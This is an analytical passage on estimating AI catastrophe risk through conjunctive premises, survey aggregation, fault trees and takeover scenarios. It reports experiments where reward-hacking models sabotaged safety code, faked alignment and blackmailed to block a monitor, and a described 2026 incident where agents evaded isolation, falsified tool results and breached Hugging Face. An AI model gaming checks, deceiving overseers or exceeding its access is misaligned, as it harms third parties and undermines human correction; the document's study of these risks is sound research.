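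Doubts can share a source too. Carlsmith explained his lower estimate partly by saying that he gives more weight than Soares to the hopeful answer on many questions, including how easy alignment is, how suddenly AI improves and how well people can correct mistakes, and that these differences add up. Their combined effect depends on how much the doubts overlap. Five doubts of 10% each reduce the probability of a conjunction by 50 percentage points if they never coincide, by 41 if they are independent and by only 10 if they always coincide. Carlsmith mentions one doubt that would undermine several premises at once, which is that it might be misguided to picture AI systems as rational agents. Someone who counts this doubt separately against each premise, then multiplies as if those doubts were independent, will be too optimistic.

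### *'Dissolving' AI Risk*

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates argued that people overestimate AI risk because they ignore their uncertainty about each step. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, but the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

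Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. He adapted Carlsmith's premises by assuming that advanced AI exists, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a premise that nobody deliberately tells the AI to do something catastrophic. The average probabilities ranged from 57%, for AI's power growing until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build the systems. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

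He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, so the answers could come from different people. It multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while 7.6% were above 35%. The mean was about 9.7%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, which is the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds, takes the nth root, where n is the number of probabilities, and converts the result back into a probability.

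The products are skewed towards zero because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product falls to 1.3%, because the drop divides it by six and the rise multiplies it by only 1.67.

The earlier example with five premises shows how strong the skew can be when each premise's probability is independently set to either 90% or 10%, with equal odds. The product is below 1% in 81% of draws, and its median is about 0.4%. Its mean is 3.1%, and more than half of that comes from the one draw in 32 where all five premises get 90% and the product is 59%.

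However, skew doesn't lower the mean. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so multiplying the ordinary averages of the survey answers also gives 9.7%, without a simulation. Bates's starting figure of 18.7% was higher only because he had averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to answers near 100%. The further drop from 9.7% to 1.6% comes from summarizing the same simulated products differently, not from new evidence about AI.

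The 1.6% figure is also sensitive to a few very low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the figure rose to about 7%.

A more serious objection is that the random picking combines an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next, as if knowing who was right about the first told us nothing about the second. In the common-cause example, the premises are either all at 90% or all at 10%, and the mean probability that all of them are true is 29.5%. Picking each premise's probability separately reduces that mean to 3.1%. The method therefore can't show that dependence is unimportant, because it removes the dependence before calculating the result.

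Asking for conditional probabilities doesn't solve this, even if each respondent correctly accounts for every link between the premises, given their own view of AI. We don't know whose view is right, so if the first premise comes true, we should judge the second by giving more weight to the respondents who expected the first.

Bates acknowledged that correlations between the answers could invalidate his method. He found few in his survey, mostly involving the question about how hard alignment is, and thought his results would hold despite them. But multiplying each person's own six answers, and then averaging over people, gives 17.3% instead of 9.7%. The geometric mean of odds rises from 1.6% to 2.3%. (Some respondents skipped questions, so the two calculations don't use exactly the same data.) Bates considered an error of this size tolerable when the estimates spread over several orders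 of magnitude. That is fair for his claim that low products are common, but separating each person's answers from one another still removed nearly half of the mean.

The higher figure isn't necessarily right. As with the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the answers may be correlated only because some people are more pessimistic than others. But a forecaster who doesn't know which respondents to trust has a good reason to keep each person's answers together, since someone who is badly wrong about one premise is probably less reliable on the next.

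### Which summary answers which question

Rheingans-Yoo objected to treating the 1.6% as a probability to bet on. If we might be in any of several worlds with different levels of risk, our probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of those levels, weighted by how likely each world is. Rheingans-Yoo worked at the foundation behind the contest Bates first wrote for, but had no part in judging it.

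In the common-cause example, half of the worlds have a 59% chance of catastrophe and half have a 0.001% chance. Someone who sells a ticket paying $100 in the event of catastrophe should therefore expect to pay out $29.50 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of only 0.38%, and someone who used it to price the ticket at 38 cents would lose about $29 per ticket on average.

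The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool several people's forecasts of one event, because it reflects the large difference between forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, which an ordinary average largely ignores. But it isn't suited to averaging over worlds. The median instead shows whether most of the simulated products are above or below a given level.

| Question | Summary | Answer from Bates's survey |
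|---|---|---|
| What is the fair betting probability if answers to different questions are unrelated? | Mean of the simulated products | 9.7% |
| What is it if we might trust any respondent's whole view? | Mean of each person's own product | 17.3% |
| Where is the middle of the simulated products? | Median | below 3% |
| What single forecast pools the simulated products as if each were a forecaster? | Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

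Bates wanted readers to look at the spread of results more than at any single number, and for planning he has a point. He compares this to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician wired it and 1% otherwise. The overall risk is still 10% if there is about an 18% chance that the bad electrician did the wiring. But the owner should now find out who did it, because a 1% risk calls for hardly any precautions, while a 50% risk calls for new wiring.

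Carlsmith told Soares that he dislikes assigning probabilities to his own probabilities, and suggested asking instead what he would conclude after more thought. In Bates's simulation, a low-risk "world" is a set of answers that may come from six different people, so the claim that we probably live in one describes the survey more than reality. It would be more useful to divide the possibilities by something researchers could discover. Bates's results suggest one candidate, whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, because answers to that question accounted for much of the difference between his low and high risk estimates.

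## Experiments and incidents that test whether the premises come together

Experiments can partly settle whether the premises share a cause. One possible shared cause is the training that teaches a system to game its proxy. If that training also makes the system hold on to its goal (P) or resist correction (R), estimates of P and R based on the behaviour of AI systems in general will be too low.

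Experiments should measure the gap between P(R | the system games its proxy) and P(R | it does not), and the matching gap for goal persistence. The systems compared have to be otherwise similar, because a more capable system might both game more and resist more. Suppose researchers test 100 models that game and 100 otherwise similar models that don't, and 30 of the gaming models and 10 of the others resist correction. The rate across all 200 is 20%. But the five-premise chain assumes a system that games, so the probability of R should be 30%, which makes the product 1.5 times as large as it would be with 20%.

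To find out whether R and P also go together, researchers would have to test every model for both and count the overlap.

### Teaching models to hack

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, starting with flattery and moving to progressively more serious forms. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite the code that set their own reward, which had never been possible in training. The models did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in seven of those they also tried to hide it. A model trained only to be helpful never did it in 100,000 trials. Retraining the models not to game the easier tasks made the tampering rarer but didn't end it.

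Taylor and colleagues (2025) used much milder material in *School of Reward Hacks*. They trained several models to copy more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on short tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The largest, GPT-4.1, also cheated in new settings. It sometimes gave dangerous advice or tried to evade shutdown, though the examples hadn't taught it to do either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this spread to broader misconduct as happening only "in some cases". The models also learned by copying cheats that other people had chosen, rather than by finding out from experience that gaming is rewarded.

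Anthropic's November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues used invented documents or a prompt to tell a pretrained model about possible hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme. As the model learned to hack, other kinds of misconduct also increased. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear aligned. The other misconduct did not emerge when the researchers prevented the model from hacking.

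In the same paper, ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Retraining had removed the fault only where people were most likely to look. This is evidence that misconduct can outlast retraining, which bears on P, and that a repair can fail unnoticed (F). It doesn't show that the model was still pursuing its original proxy.

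Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the core of the experiment on an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which an honest solution would fail, and hints about how to cheat. For comparison, they trained copies of the model in the same environment with the loopholes closed. They then scored every model on ten measures of misconduct. In the one that comes close to testing R, the model learns that a company is about to install a monitor that can detect misalignment, and it could use blackmail to stop this. The average score across the ten measures rose as the models began to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. This is the cleanest comparison so far, but it covers one model and only five training runs in the main condition, and another AI model did the grading.

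Other attempts have found much less. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open models. The models learned to hack consistently, but in a discussion of the results, the researchers agreed that rates of misconduct were low on every test except one, in which the model can frame a colleague for breaking the rules. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports another largely negative result, in models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The invented documents in some of Anthropic's runs may therefore have contributed to the effect, though Jose and Stastny also found it without them.

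*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that sabotage of oversight increased in a version of o3-mini that hacked its rewards and decreased in a version that didn't. But the score on the paper's main measure of general misalignment stayed at 0%. A model can apparently become more likely to undermine oversight without becoming generally malicious, so a low score on a broad test doesn't rule out R.

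Models also differ in whether hacking itself, which is one part of P, carries over to new tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models hacked more on the new exploits whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models hacked more only when explicitly asked. So the GPT-OSS models picked up something like a general tendency to hack, and the Qwen models mainly got better at cheating on request.

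### Changing what a hack means to the model

A model that learns to cheat may pick up other misconduct because it already associates cheating with being a bad AI. If so, telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable for the task should reduce the other misconduct. This technique is called inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked almost every time. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, it brought the scores down to about the level of models that had never learned to hack.

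These results show that proxy gaming can occur without its supposed consequences. In the example with 100 gaming models, inoculation might reduce the number that resist correction from 30 towards 10, even if all 100 still game. Gaming would then be a poor candidate for a common cause. The cause would be whatever the model has learned that gaming implies, which developers can partly control.

The technique isn't reliable, however. At the UK institute, a prompt that asked the model to hack was associated with the highest average rate of misconduct, though Golechha and colleagues considered the error bars too wide to conclude much. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which tested the effect of a training prompt on hacking itself, reports that two small Qwen models hacked nearly every time with an added line in their instructions and almost never once the researchers removed it. This counts against P, since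 a habit that depends on one line of text is hardly a standing goal. But the habit could return if a user wrote something similar.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, in case developers couldn't control its later training. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and kept this view when challenged. After it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Some of the misconduct predated the hacking, since the documents alone had made the model more willing to interfere with the monitor. But the difference remained when the researchers left out the test for monitor interference.

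Someone who checked this repair by asking the model what it believed would have concluded that it had worked. This is a small, artificial example of a failed fix, and the model did nothing to resist it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association between hacking and misconduct that the model had already learned from human writing. When they used documents to create a new association, between hacking and a particular style of moral reasoning, that association did carry over into later behaviour.

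Their explanation raises the possibility that all this misconduct is imitation. People have written a great deal about AI systems that cheat and then turn on their makers, and a model that has learned to cheat may continue the story. This doesn't make R false while the model is imitating, because the imitation can still do harm. It does weaken the case for P, because behaviour that developers can change with a sentence may not last. However, the Anthropic model kept misbehaving as an agent after its safety training, so some of this behaviour is hard to remove. Later training can also undo good behaviour. Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI in which the benefits of early alignment training often didn't survive it.

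### The break-in at Hugging Face

These experiments used contrived tests, and none of the models could do much damage, but the break-in of July 2026 involved real companies. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. It had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

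Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

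The attack was clearly proxy gaming. It is less clear how many of the five premises were true.

**Affordances.** OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 records that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. This took considerable skill, but a breach of two companies falls far short of the very large harm that A requires. One agent also held a key that could have deleted or restarted working Hugging Face servers. It decided on ethical grounds not to use the key, but continued the attack.

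The agents acquired most of this access themselves in order to beat the test, and OpenAI found that those with larger reasoning budgets could be more likely to join in. The five-premise chain puts A before P, but here pursuing a proxy helped create the affordances. If this is typical, A and P are positively dependent even when a system starts with very little access.

**Goal persistence.** The agents continued for days, and some passed their notes to other agents when their own time was running out. Training also contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of systems outside the task had both increased over the training runs behind the main model, and that some of this had earned rewards. On 6 July the company wiped the message board that earlier agents had built, but by 8 July new agents had built others.

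Two findings suggest that the agents were reacting to their situation instead of pursuing a standing goal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions it uses in its products can reduce this kind of intrusion more than a hundredfold. Neither finding shows what would happen after retraining, because OpenAI shut the main model down.

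The agents' goal is also hard to identify. Some gave up their own chance of passing, or risked crashing, to run experiments that would help the others, which a system devoted to its own score wouldn't do. The goal that persisted looks more like beating the test together, and OpenAI's training in collaboration between agents may have encouraged it.

**Correction-resistance.** The evidence for R is weaker than it first appears. The agents often evaded automated security checks, and about 7% of the transcripts contain tool results the agents had falsified. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents aimed these falsifications at the scorer, and saw only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some of those that Wijk and colleagues quote noted the loss of access or waited. The agents who volunteered for risky experiments weren't trying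 to preserve themselves.

However, none of the agents warned a human, and the investigators found only three to six examples of an agent considering it. The agents had also created administrator accounts, 22 of which OpenAI later had to remove, and this made the clean-up harder whatever the agents intended. R is about preventing people from changing a system or shutting it down, and the record contains little sign of that. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material, so they can't rule out deception that it missed or concealed.

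Some of OpenAI's repairs failed. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a series of warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

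But OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, after connecting its own alerts with the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed, and shut down the main model on 25 July. As far as the record shows, this worked, so F was true of the early repairs but not of the final one. The delay would have mattered far more if the agents had been able to do permanent damage in the meantime.

Anyone repairing a system late also has to deal with what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had stored, and used it to regain administrator access. The access outlasted the agents that had obtained it, although no single system had kept its goal throughout.

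The irreversibility premise was false in this case. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems. Nobody can make leaked data private again, but that loss was far from catastrophic.

### What one incident can show

People investigate an incident because something went badly wrong, which usually takes several failures at once. OpenAI attributes the break-in to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The record of such incidents can make unrelated failures look connected. Suppose a model cheats aggressively in 10% of 1,000 tests and the monitoring is poor in 10%, independently. Both happen in ten tests, only one happens in 180, and neither happens in 810. If outsiders hear only about the ten, they will always see aggressive cheating and poor monitoring together. To detect a real connection, they would need to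 know about the other 990.

The incident is closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often AI systems behave like this. Most of the 700 attackers were copies of one model, and they were reading one another's messages. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in.

The rise in cheating and probing during training is better evidence that the two go together, because OpenAI measured both over time, but it still lacks a comparison group. Jose and Stastny could train a model with the loopholes closed and see whether the misconduct still appeared, but OpenAI hasn't reported doing this for its research model. Longer training may have made the model more capable and persistent, and so more likely both to cheat and to probe.

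### Whether OpenAI's repairs failed again

OpenAI's August report lists many further repairs, including stricter isolation, automated monitoring of models' reasoning during training and testing, and a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made that judgement.

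The further incidents that OpenAI reported in September 2026 don't by themselves show that the August repairs failed. The incidents may have happened well before OpenAI reported them, and many of the repairs were still in progress. If monitoring caught a new escape quickly and staff stopped it, the escape would show only that isolation had failed. An incident would be evidence for F if repairs already covered the system and the misconduct continued despite them. The events of 5 to 8 July meet that standard because OpenAI made its repairs, restarted the tests and saw agents get round the new restrictions within days.

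A series of incidents would still matter even if staff contained each one. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, yet cheating rose during the training of its research model. If new hacks keep appearing as fast as the company removes old ones, that supports the version of F in which a patch only moves the gaming elsewhere. Outsiders can't yet judge whether this is happening. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether training caused such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered neither question.

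### Which links have evidence

| Possible link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Gaming raises R | Experiments found it in some models but not others, and changing the training prompt often weakens it |
| Gaming raises P | Hacking spreads to new tasks in some models, and misconduct outlasted safety training in one |
| P raises A | One incident, with no comparison group |
| A raises R | None from these experiments, which mainly compared versions of the same model |
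| P and R occur together | None, because nobody has counted the overlap |
| R raises F | None, and the early repairs in July failed without clear resistance |
| Any premise raises I | None |

The first link has the best support, which justifies giving R a somewhat higher probability for a system that games its proxy than for AI systems in general. That support doesn't justify anything like the 29.5% that came from assuming a single strong cause of all five premises, because the experiments have tested at most two of the five.

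Irreversibility is the hardest premise to study because no AI system has yet done permanent harm on a large scale. Smaller incidents are a poor guide to it. OpenAI and Hugging Face recovered with the help of engineers, outside security experts and systems that the agents hadn't damaged, but a catastrophe might destroy resources like these.

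## Which premises can replace one another

OpenAI's early repairs in July 2026 failed even though its agents showed little sign of resisting correction. The five-premise chain counts only cases in which the system resists, so it leaves out any catastrophe in which repairs fail without resistance. Engineers use fault trees to describe failures that can happen by more than one route, and Barrett and Baum (2017) applied the method to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*.

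### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree has a failure at the top, called the top event, and branches down into the conditions that could produce it. The levels are connected by gates. An "and" gate requires everything directly below it to happen, while an "or" gate requires at least one thing to happen. The tree for the flooded cellar has an "or" gate at the top. One branch is the burst pipe, and the other is an "and" gate that requires both heavy rain and a failed pump.

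A cut set is a set of conditions that together suffice for the top event. It is a *minimal cut set* if it no longer suffices once any one condition is removed. The cellar has two minimal cut sets, {rain, dead pump} and {burst pipe}. Rain plus a burst pipe would also flood it, but that set isn't minimal because the burst pipe alone is enough. A condition that appears in every minimal cut set is necessary for the top event, while one that appears in only some of them can be replaced by other conditions.

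The top event in Barrett and Baum's tree is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Six conditions must all hold:

- such a superintelligence is possible;
- someone builds the "seed" AI that starts improving itself;
- containment fails;
- people fail to give the AI safe goals;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from causing the catastrophe.

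This level of the tree is as conjunctive as Carlsmith's argument, but there are alternatives further down. The seed AI could be a new design, a copy of a whole human brain in software, or something else. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model, and running the model. Since "and" and "or" alternate down the tree, it makes little sense to ask whether the argument as a whole is conjunctive or disjunctive.

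AND and OR gates are easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people fail to contain the finished superintelligence, but in the next sentence they require both failures. Both must be necessary, since either safeguard alone would stop the AI from taking over.

In other places Barrett and Baum don't know which gate is correct, so they label it "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction while it improves itself. If any one measure is enough for safety, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, but if safety needs all four, a single failure makes it unsafe. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the probability that the AI is unsafe is about 6% in the first case and 94% in the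 second. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the tree a probability and combining the results, but they don't put numbers on the tree themselves because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain.

### The tree for proxy gaming

Correction fails if the system keeps its goal and resists (P and R), or if people's own repairs fail (F). Catastrophe also needs affordances (A) and irreversibility (I), so the structure is:

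A and I and ((P and R) or F)

The minimal cut sets are {A, I, P, R} and {A, I, F}.

Goal persistence is missing from the set with F because a goal doesn't have to survive retraining if nobody notices the gaming or tries to remove it. If each patch moves the gaming to a new measure, the original goal can disappear while the harm continues. But the gaming must last long enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks this requires all of P should include P in both routes, which gives the structure from earlier sections, A and P and (R or F) and I.

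If the premises are independent and each has a probability of 50%, the calculation is:

P((P and R) or F) = 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.625

P(catastrophe) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.156

With the common cause from the earlier example, each premise has a 90% chance of being true in dangerous worlds and a 10% chance in safe ones. The same calculation then gives 79.5% in dangerous worlds and 0.1% in safe ones, for an average of 39.8%.

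| | Premises independent | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five premises required | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| F can replace P and R | 15.6% | 39.8% |

Letting F replace P and R makes catastrophe five times as likely if the premises are independent, but only about a third more likely if they share the common cause. In a dangerous world all five premises usually hold anyway, so the extra route seldom makes a difference. We therefore can't correct the 3.1% by multiplying it by 5 for the extra route and then by 9.4 for the common cause, which would give an impossible 148%.

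No result from this tree can exceed the probability that A and I both hold, which is 25% if the premises are independent and 41% with the common cause. The 39.8% result is close to the 41% limit. If one strong cause lies behind all the premises, whether AI systems will resist correction hardly affects the total.

Lowering one premise matters more when the premises are independent, though still less than it would in the chain. The next table shows the effect of lowering each premise in turn from 50% to 10%, assuming independence.

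| Premise lowered to 10% | All five required | F can replace P and R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 15.6% |
| A or I | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| F | 0.6% | 8.1% |
| P or R | 0.6% | 13.1% |

Doubt about any premise is equally damaging in the chain, but in the tree, showing that AI systems rarely resist correction lowers the total only from 15.6% to 13.1%. The weak laboratory evidence for resistance is therefore a less serious problem for the argument than it first appears. Doubts about premise A or premise I still reduce the total by four-fifths.

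The tree also assumes that resistance always succeeds. If it succeeds only half the time, the total falls slightly, to 14.1%. A more basic objection is that F might not be enough without R, perhaps because people can always switch off a system that doesn't resist, however badly their other repairs have gone. Someone unsure about this can use Barrett and Baum's method. Assigning the two-route tree a probability of 70% and the five-premise chain 30% gives a total of 11.9%.

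### Harm that is irreversible at once

Both routes involve a failure of correction, but a system might do all its damage before anyone could correct it. For example, a government might let an AI launch nuclear weapons, and the AI might start a war because this somehow improves its score. Even if the AI didn't resist when engineers shut it down an hour later, and they successfully fixed the fault, the damage would already be done.

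Such a system wouldn't need to be especially intelligent. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also allow that a permanent outcome may occur during a catastrophe, not only after attempts at recovery have failed.

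H denotes this condition, in which harm is done before correction can begin. It adds a third minimal cut set, {A, I, H}. Condition I still has to be listed separately because people can recover from some sudden disasters.

The extra route makes little difference to the total unless H is quite likely. If H has an independent probability of 10%, the total rises from 15.6% to 16.6%. Even if H were certain, the total would be only 25%, because A and I would still be required. A low figure for H seems reasonable for most systems, because gaming usually shows up in small ways first, as it did in METR's tests. But a system could behave well until a new ability gave it a much more harmful way of scoring.

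One could instead count a repair that comes too late as a failed fix, which would raise the probability of F and make H unnecessary. Either choice is fine, as long as no case is counted under both F and H.

### Sotala's alternatives

Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that AI could lead to disaster in any of several ways. Most discussion had focused on one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala agrees with critics that this story has too many specific details to be likely, but argues that most of those details can be replaced by others.

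The AI might not need superintelligence, because great skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation might be enough. It might not need to escape either, because its owners could release it to make money, to respect its rights, or simply because they trusted it. A company could also officially keep its AI as an adviser but follow all its advice, because the advice had never been wrong and no employee wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

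Most of these alternatives are different ways of satisfying A. Either superintelligence or narrower skills would give an AI the ability to do vast harm, and escape, release or influence over a company would each give it access. These alternatives make A harder to reject, but A is still required. If an AI could gain access in three independent ways with a 20% chance each, the chance that at least one would work is 49%.

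The adviser example is also relevant to F, because nobody has tried to correct the AI and so it has had no reason to resist. The same is true in Sotala's "gradual takeover", in which people know that handing decisions to AI systems is risky but keep doing it because the systems are profitable and so much now depends on them.

Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs" is closer to the route through H. Many developers build AI systems with bad goals and only moderate abilities. Each system attacks early, despite poor odds, because a more capable rival might act first. People contain the attacks, but only after catastrophic damage. None of these systems gains what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to achieve complete world domination. Sotala's lower threshold is a *major* strategic advantage, enough to pose a risk of catastrophe. He counts serious global harm with at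 least ten million deaths as a catastrophe.

That definition doesn't require I, since humanity could lose ten million people and recover. Removing I from the two-route tree doubles the total from 15.6% to 31%. But the higher figure is for a less severe outcome, so it isn't evidence that permanent catastrophe is more likely than the original tree implied. Sotala does suggest that a disaster of this size could contribute to a permanent one by disrupting institutions and making long-term planning harder, so that people handle the next dangerous AI even worse.

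### Christiano's two kinds of failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a story much closer to proxy gaming. Machine learning makes society far better at achieving whatever it can measure, and the measures gradually diverge from what people want. For example, police forces use machine learning to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer, and eventually they do this by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

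For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. But the work becomes too complex for human reasoning, so they hand it to machines, which also optimise something easy to measure. This is F in two of its forms, because patches move the gaming elsewhere and no country can slow down to make repairs without falling behind economically and militarily.

In this story, millions of systems pursuing simple goals together end up opposing large-scale reform, even though no single system has to resist correction. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compares the situation to delegating all the work to 100 billion employees. He says people eventually can't reverse the change because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he mostly means the AIs, doesn't want them to.

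Here F and I are strongly dependent, because a permanent failure of correction makes the loss of control permanent. If we assume that kind of F, 50% is too low a probability for I. Using 90% instead increases the probability of the route through A, F and I from 12.5% to 22.5%. But 90% is appropriate only if F means that repairs keep failing indefinitely, which is less likely than a few failed repairs.

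Christiano's other story relies on P and R. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and such systems would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence. Selecting systems that seem trustworthy would then favor those best at seeming so. These systems behave well until some shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, leaves society unable to recover if many automated systems fail together. Then they stop cooperating.

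This story also requires influence-seeking to arise, survive training, escape detection and spread through important institutions, and people must fail to reduce their dependence on the machines in time. Christiano admits that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers.

A is easy to miss in the slower story because that story has no dramatic attack. One commenter on the post objected that readers wrongly imagine a future without robot armies. AI systems that took control from humanity would have to control or create military power that people couldn't defeat, even if the systems never had to use it.

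In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that one could remove almost any single factor he discusses and some risk would remain. Many of these factors make catastrophe more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it, so his claim doesn't quite mean that each one is a separate route. Barrett and Baum represent such influences with arrows instead of gates. In their diagram, boards that review risky research can affect whether anyone builds a seed AI and whether its developers try to contain it.

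### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which happen abruptly, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and violations of rights have already damaged institutions and trust when a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

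No single AI in this scenario needs the power to destroy civilisation, so rejecting A because no one system will ever have enough reach does not rule the scenario out. The systems together do need enough reach, so the scenario still requires a looser version of A.

The scenario also depends on premise I, which is its weakest point. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and the world's economies did recover from the pandemic's disruption.

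Much of the harm also has little to do with proxy gaming. Criminals can use an AI that does exactly what they ask, and automation can put people out of work even when it performs well. A system that manipulates users to keep their attention would be gaming a proxy, but such manipulation is only part of the scenario. Most of the scenario's probability belongs in an estimate of AI catastrophe in general, and if all of it were added to the tree for proxy gaming, the tree would no longer estimate the risk from proxy gaming alone.

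*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores a related route. It deliberately assumes that no AI has the boundless ambition found in takeover stories, that no single actor dominates the world, and that change is slow enough for people to follow. Three claims must still hold: AI causes several distinct harms, the harms make one another much worse, and the combined result is an existential catastrophe. The first claim is easy to accept. As an illustration, if it has a probability of 95% and the other two have probabilities of 20% and 10%, each given the earlier claims, the probability that all three hold is 1.9%. Bales argues that the scenario is plausible enough to study, but gives no probability.

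The table compares the scenarios from Sotala, Christiano and Kasirzadeh with the cut sets.

| Scenario | Nearest cut set | Some further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Classic takeover | A, I, P, R | The AI improves rapidly and escapes |
| Gradual takeover | A, I, F | People keep delegating despite known risks |
| Desperate AIs | A, H (and I if the harm must be permanent) | Several AIs expect their rivals to act first |
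| Measures that drift from their purpose | A, I, F | The problem spreads across most major institutions |
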